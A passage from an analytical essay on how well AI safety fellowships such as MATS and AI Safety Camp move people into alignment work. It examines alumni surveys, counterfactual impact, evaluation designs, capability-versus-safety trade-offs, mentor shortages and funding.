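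Non-response matters more than the labels. A 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 reported alignment work. If half of the non-respondents also worked in alignment, the true share was 63%. It was 36% if none of them did and 90% if all of them did.

A second survey, in late 2025, drew replies from 123 fellows, about 28% of the 446 MATS had trained by around the end of that year. The published analysis covers 106 of these replies and is inconsistent. In the summary, MATS puts the share working at an AI safety organisation at "50–80%+" across cohorts, but the table beside it shows 83% to 100%, along with 50% to 100% at frontier labs. In total, the table's figures put about 101 of the 106 people at a safety organisation and about 86 at a frontier lab, so at least 81 would have had to be at both.

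That is implausible if the columns show people's current employers. Perhaps respondents could tick several kinds of organisation, or the analysis miscoded their answers. Either way, neither column can be used as an employment rate. Another problem is that 33 of the 106 were in the summer 2025 cohort, whose programme held its closing symposium on 22 August (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025, *MATS 8.0 Research Projects*). Many of those 33 were probably still on MATS funding or about to start an extension, so their answers are weak evidence about retention.

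The third data set is wider, covering 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI, which specialises in AI governance. The researcher who compiled it estimated from participants' career profiles that 4.5%, or about 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. The share still in AI safety was close to MATS's own figure.

These estimates don't depend on who answers a survey, but they are rough. The compiler used AI tools to extract the data, did not formally define safety work, and advised readers to treat the results as a general indication. Some of the 30 may work on policy or operations rather than capabilities. At least a third of the 647 attended fellowships in governance, policy or journalism, and would not be doing alignment research in any case. "Still in safety" also doesn't always mean a job, because the sample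 includes people who were still on a fellowship, and 11% went on to do another one.

More recently, MATS itself reported that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. Leaving out later graduates is sensible because it excludes nearly everyone on an extension. MATS's longer-running career records show about eight alumni in safety roles for each one in a capability role. If both figures describe the same people, about 10% of alumni do capability work, seven times the share in the 2024 survey.

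| Data | People covered | In safety | In capability work |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 of about 157 | 78% | 1.4% |
| MATS survey, late 2025 | 106 | 50–80%+ or 83–100% | No usable figure |
| Profiles from nine fellowships | 647 | Similar to MATS | 4.5% at frontier labs outside safety teams |
| MATS career records | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | 80% | About 10%, if the 8:1 ratio applies |

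Publication records are a useful check because they don't depend on alumni answering a survey. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives figures by cohort. Added together, they show that 203 of 295 fellows (69%) from the programmes before the latest one had published something since taking part. In the latest cohort, which had had only about six months to publish, 12 of 87 had done so. The figures don't separate safety papers from others, but they suggest that most alumni stay in research of some kind.

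Retention therefore seems to be 60% to 80% for fellowships of this kind, so the invented value of 0.7 in the opening model looks reasonable. That value may be too high for a state programme whose students care less about safety when they arrive.

### Whether they would have done it anyway

These figures don't show what a fellowship changes, because MATS chooses people who already want to work on safety. Its application asks candidates to rank the risks from AI, and MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes a score from 0 to 100 for how closely their ranking matches a reference list. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. In the nine-fellowship data, 15% of MATS fellows had already done another safety fellowship.

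Kidd explains that MATS emphasises "acceleration over conversion" because producing a researcher from scratch takes a long time and many people drop out. Many of the applicants it rejects are already proficient researchers or engineers, some with safety experience.

The cost of each additional safety researcher depends heavily on how many fellows would have worked in safety anyway. Suppose 100 technical fellows cost $67,200 each and 80 go on to work in safety. If 20 of those 80 would have done so without the fellowship, the programme added 60 researchers at $112,000 each. If 60 would have, it added 20 at $336,000 each.

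Fellowships also add value by helping people start sooner, which the model at the start leaves out because it counts only where people end up, not when. If those 60 people each started a year earlier than they otherwise would have, the field gained 60 years of work. That could be worth more than the 20 extra careers if AI is about to take over much of the research.

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into project teams with a research mentor for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned an evaluation from Arb Research, which followed 101 participants' careers from before the camp to after it and asked whether those who moved into safety would have done so without the camp. The resulting *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimates that 5–10% of participants plausibly become safety researchers. In a fundraising appeal, AI Safety Camp quoted a preliminary cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new safety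 researcher.

The camp could be more cost-effective than MATS at those prices, even though a far smaller share of its participants end up in the field. But the estimate depends on the evaluators' guesses about what participants would have done otherwise, and a new researcher from a short camp may need much more training than a MATS fellow.

The funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, surveyed people in the field about what influenced them. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that over 60% of several hundred respondents named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* relies partly on this survey to argue that such projects have had large and predictable effects. The survey is decent evidence that some people needed encouragement to enter the field. However, it covers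 only people who are now in the field, and they may credit a programme they enjoyed with a decision they had already made.

### Comparing people who just got in with people who just missed

A better method, as with the Alignment Project's shortlist, would compare applicants just above and just below the line for acceptance.

Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff score that MATS used in 2026 would not show the fellowship's effect, because most people in both groups did not get a fellowship. Passing the cutoff only gave applicants a chance to impress a mentor, and mentors almost never ranked those who had barely passed.

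The mentors' rankings are more promising. In summer 2026, 126 people received offers and 63 went on a waiting list. An evaluator could compare the 63 lowest-ranked people with offers to the 63 on the waiting list, and check after two years who was working on safety, when they had started and what they had published. Because the selection process is imprecise, luck must decide many of the close calls, which helps the comparison.

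One cohort is too small to measure the fellowship's effect reliably. If about 70% of each group would work on safety without the fellowship's help, a difference of less than about 16 percentage points could easily be chance. Pooling six cohorts of the same size would reduce that threshold to six or seven points. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in autumn 2026, so collecting six would take two years of admissions.

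Rejected applicants also reapply. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 569 returning applicants in the summer 2026 pool, or 26%. If someone on the waiting list gets in six months later, comparing the waiting-list group with the group first offered places will understate the effect of the fellowship. The evaluator should still keep that person in the waiting-list group, since moving them would add the most persistent people to the other group. The comparison would then measure the effect of an offer now, which is what a funder needs to know when deciding whether to pay for another place.

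A lottery would be an even cleaner test. When mentors can't choose between two candidates, MATS could draw lots for the place and track what both go on to do. This would need applicants' permission, and some mentors would dislike it, but it would cost very little.

MATS appears to want this kind of evidence. It admits in a September 2026 job advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), that its understanding of its own impact is "more qualitative than it should be", although it directs tens of millions of dollars a year. The new analyst is to measure the value of each additional fellow and mentor.

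### If half the alumni do capability work

Some people worry that fellowships train researchers for the companies racing to build more capable AI. One defence is that a programme can help even if many of its alumni join those companies, because the safety field is much smaller and each newcomer increases it by a larger proportion. For example, if there were 10,000 capability researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a fellowship added 500 to each group, the totals would be 10,500 and 1,500. The ratio of capability to safety researchers would fall from 10:1 to 7:1.

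The arithmetic is right, but this test is so easy that a programme could pass it with results few donors would want. The ratio of capability to safety researchers improves whenever more than one in eleven alumni go into safety. A programme that sent 900 people into capability research and 100 into safety would lower it from 10:1 to 9.9:1.

Critics reply that the absolute pace of capability research matters as well as the ratio. Suppose dangerous systems are five years away and progress is proportional to the number of capability researchers. With 10,500 of them, those systems arrive in 4.76 years, about three months sooner. Safety researchers still get more done before then, because 1,500 people working for 4.76 years do about 7,140 years of work, compared with 5,000 without the fellowship. But there are three fewer months for anything that extra safety researchers can't speed up, such as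 legislation, treaty negotiations and experiments that have to be done in sequence.

The result also depends on who the 500 are. Many capability researchers work on problems that hardly affect the most advanced models, while a MATS alumnus on a frontier lab's pretraining team may affect them a lot. If each of the 500 did as much for capabilities as ten typical researchers, the effective totals would be 15,000 and 1,500. The ratio would be back at 10:1, and the dangerous systems would arrive 20 months early.

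MATS staff have argued that one additional fellow working in safety is worth five to ten additional typical capability researchers, and one of them has more recently put the figure nearer 100. By any of these estimates, a programme whose alumni split evenly between safety and capabilities would be well worth running. But the estimates are judgements by people who run a safety fellowship.

The fellowship's effect also depends on how many of the 500 would have gone into capability research anyway. AI is already among the best-paid and most prestigious fields, so a fellowship probably draws in few people who would otherwise have stayed out. If 450 of the 500 would have joined without it, the fellowship added only 50 capability researchers. The same correction applies to the 500 in safety.

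Sceptics also point out that earlier efforts to interest talented people in the risks of AI contributed to the rise of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that these efforts may therefore have done more harm than good. Defenders reply that anyone who counts the labs as a harm must also count the whole field of AI safety as a benefit. That seems fair, but it remains quite uncertain whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

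Actual fellowships do much better than an even split. If 1,000 alumni divided as MATS's recent figures suggest, with 800 in safety and 100 in capability work, there would be 10,100 capability researchers and 1,800 safety researchers, a ratio of 5.6:1. The pace argument is much weaker here because capability research grows by only 1%. It would matter more for a state programme that taught the same skills to people with no particular interest in safety.

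### Mentors and senior posts

Fellowships can't grow just by accepting more applicants, because each fellow needs a mentor. In summer 2025, 98 MATS fellows worked with 57 mentors. MATS cohorts now have about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Technical safety work had about 620 full-time-equivalent staff in 2025, or about six for each of those 100 mentors, although some of the mentors work on policy.

Many people offer to mentor. MATS accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026, so the shortage is of mentors it considers good enough. Mentors' time is also limited. In the 2024 survey, the mentors whom alumni found less valuable generally had little time for their fellows or little experience of mentoring.

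The shortage of supervisors also limits hiring after a fellowship. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described many talented junior people and too few senior ones to supervise them. Organisations that can't spare the time to train anyone hire only people who need little supervision, and they rely heavily on references from researchers they trust. Some interviewees found that a three-month project was too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close direction.

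These are impressions from a small group, and MATS has an interest in being seen as the answer to a talent shortage. Still, the impressions fit the earlier suggestion that leaders are scarce while graduates compete for junior posts. The interviewees also expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years. AI agents have improved quickly since then, so this may already be happening.

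Some growth limits were deliberate. *AI safety undervalues founders* criticises funders for holding back young organisations, partly because an influential 2022 memo warned that rapid growth would dilute the field. Frontier AI companies meanwhile doubled or tripled in size each year. The fear of dilution persists. One critic claims that half of the fellows finishing a MATS programme couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival. MATS disputes this, but accepts that many of its mentors now value experimental skill more than knowledge of AI safety strategy. Fellows chosen for that skill are also the ones a capability team would most like to hire.

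### Experienced staff at consultancies

Another way to address the shortage is to hire people who already have the technical skills. *How much technical talent is there?* identified 403 consultancies that offer machine-learning services and employ about 3.27 million people in total. It estimated from LinkedIn profiles that about 1,121 of these people could do technical machine-learning research, with an 80% confidence interval of 252 to 3,165.

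That could be nearly twice the technical safety workforce of 2025, but the estimate is shaky. In testing, the method wrongly accepted about 7% of unsuitable CVs, a rate that would add some 240,000 people across all 3.27 million. The result therefore depends heavily on the researchers' assumption about how rare such skills are. When they applied the same method to Anthropic, it found nine machine-learning researchers among 2,000 employees, which they acknowledge is far too low.

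In a more encouraging practical test, eight firms spent three days building and testing a method for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. The researchers recommended three firms outright, all with scores above 90%, and two with conditions. The AI agents that tried the task scored 30–40%, but those were 2025 models. Current ones would probably do much better, so the firms' advantage in carrying out a well-specified task may not last.

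Even the best firms wanted what the researchers call a "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher who decides what to build and why. Consultancies could therefore give a senior researcher more help without training anyone, but they would rely on the same small group of people who mentor fellows.

### Who pays for fellowships

Philanthropists pay for most of these fellowships. In 2024, Open Philanthropy granted $3.4 million for two MATS cohorts (*MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*). Funding for training has grown since. A September 2026 post listed in EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* announced that Kairos, which runs safety talent programmes, had raised $50 million.

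Private funding can also stop abruptly. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, has supported doctoral students and postdocs in AI safety and governance since 2021. It announced on its *Fellowships* page that it would take no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme, and gave no date for reopening them. Someone who finishes a twelve-week fellowship and wants to start a doctorate in 2027 therefore has one fewer place to apply for funding.

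No government appears to have funded a short, mentored fellowship designed to move people into alignment research. The closest public support is in kind, from staff of Britain's AI Security Institute who mentor at MATS. Money is not the main obstacle. A hundred technical places at $67,200 each would cost $6.7 million before housing, food and staff, which is less than the $7.5 million a year of public money in NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme.

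Finding mentors would be harder, because a state fellowship that recruited from the existing pool would mostly take them from MATS and similar programmes. A government could enlarge the pool by paying universities to release experienced machine-learning professors from teaching for a term, so that they could work alongside an alignment researcher and then mentor fellows themselves.
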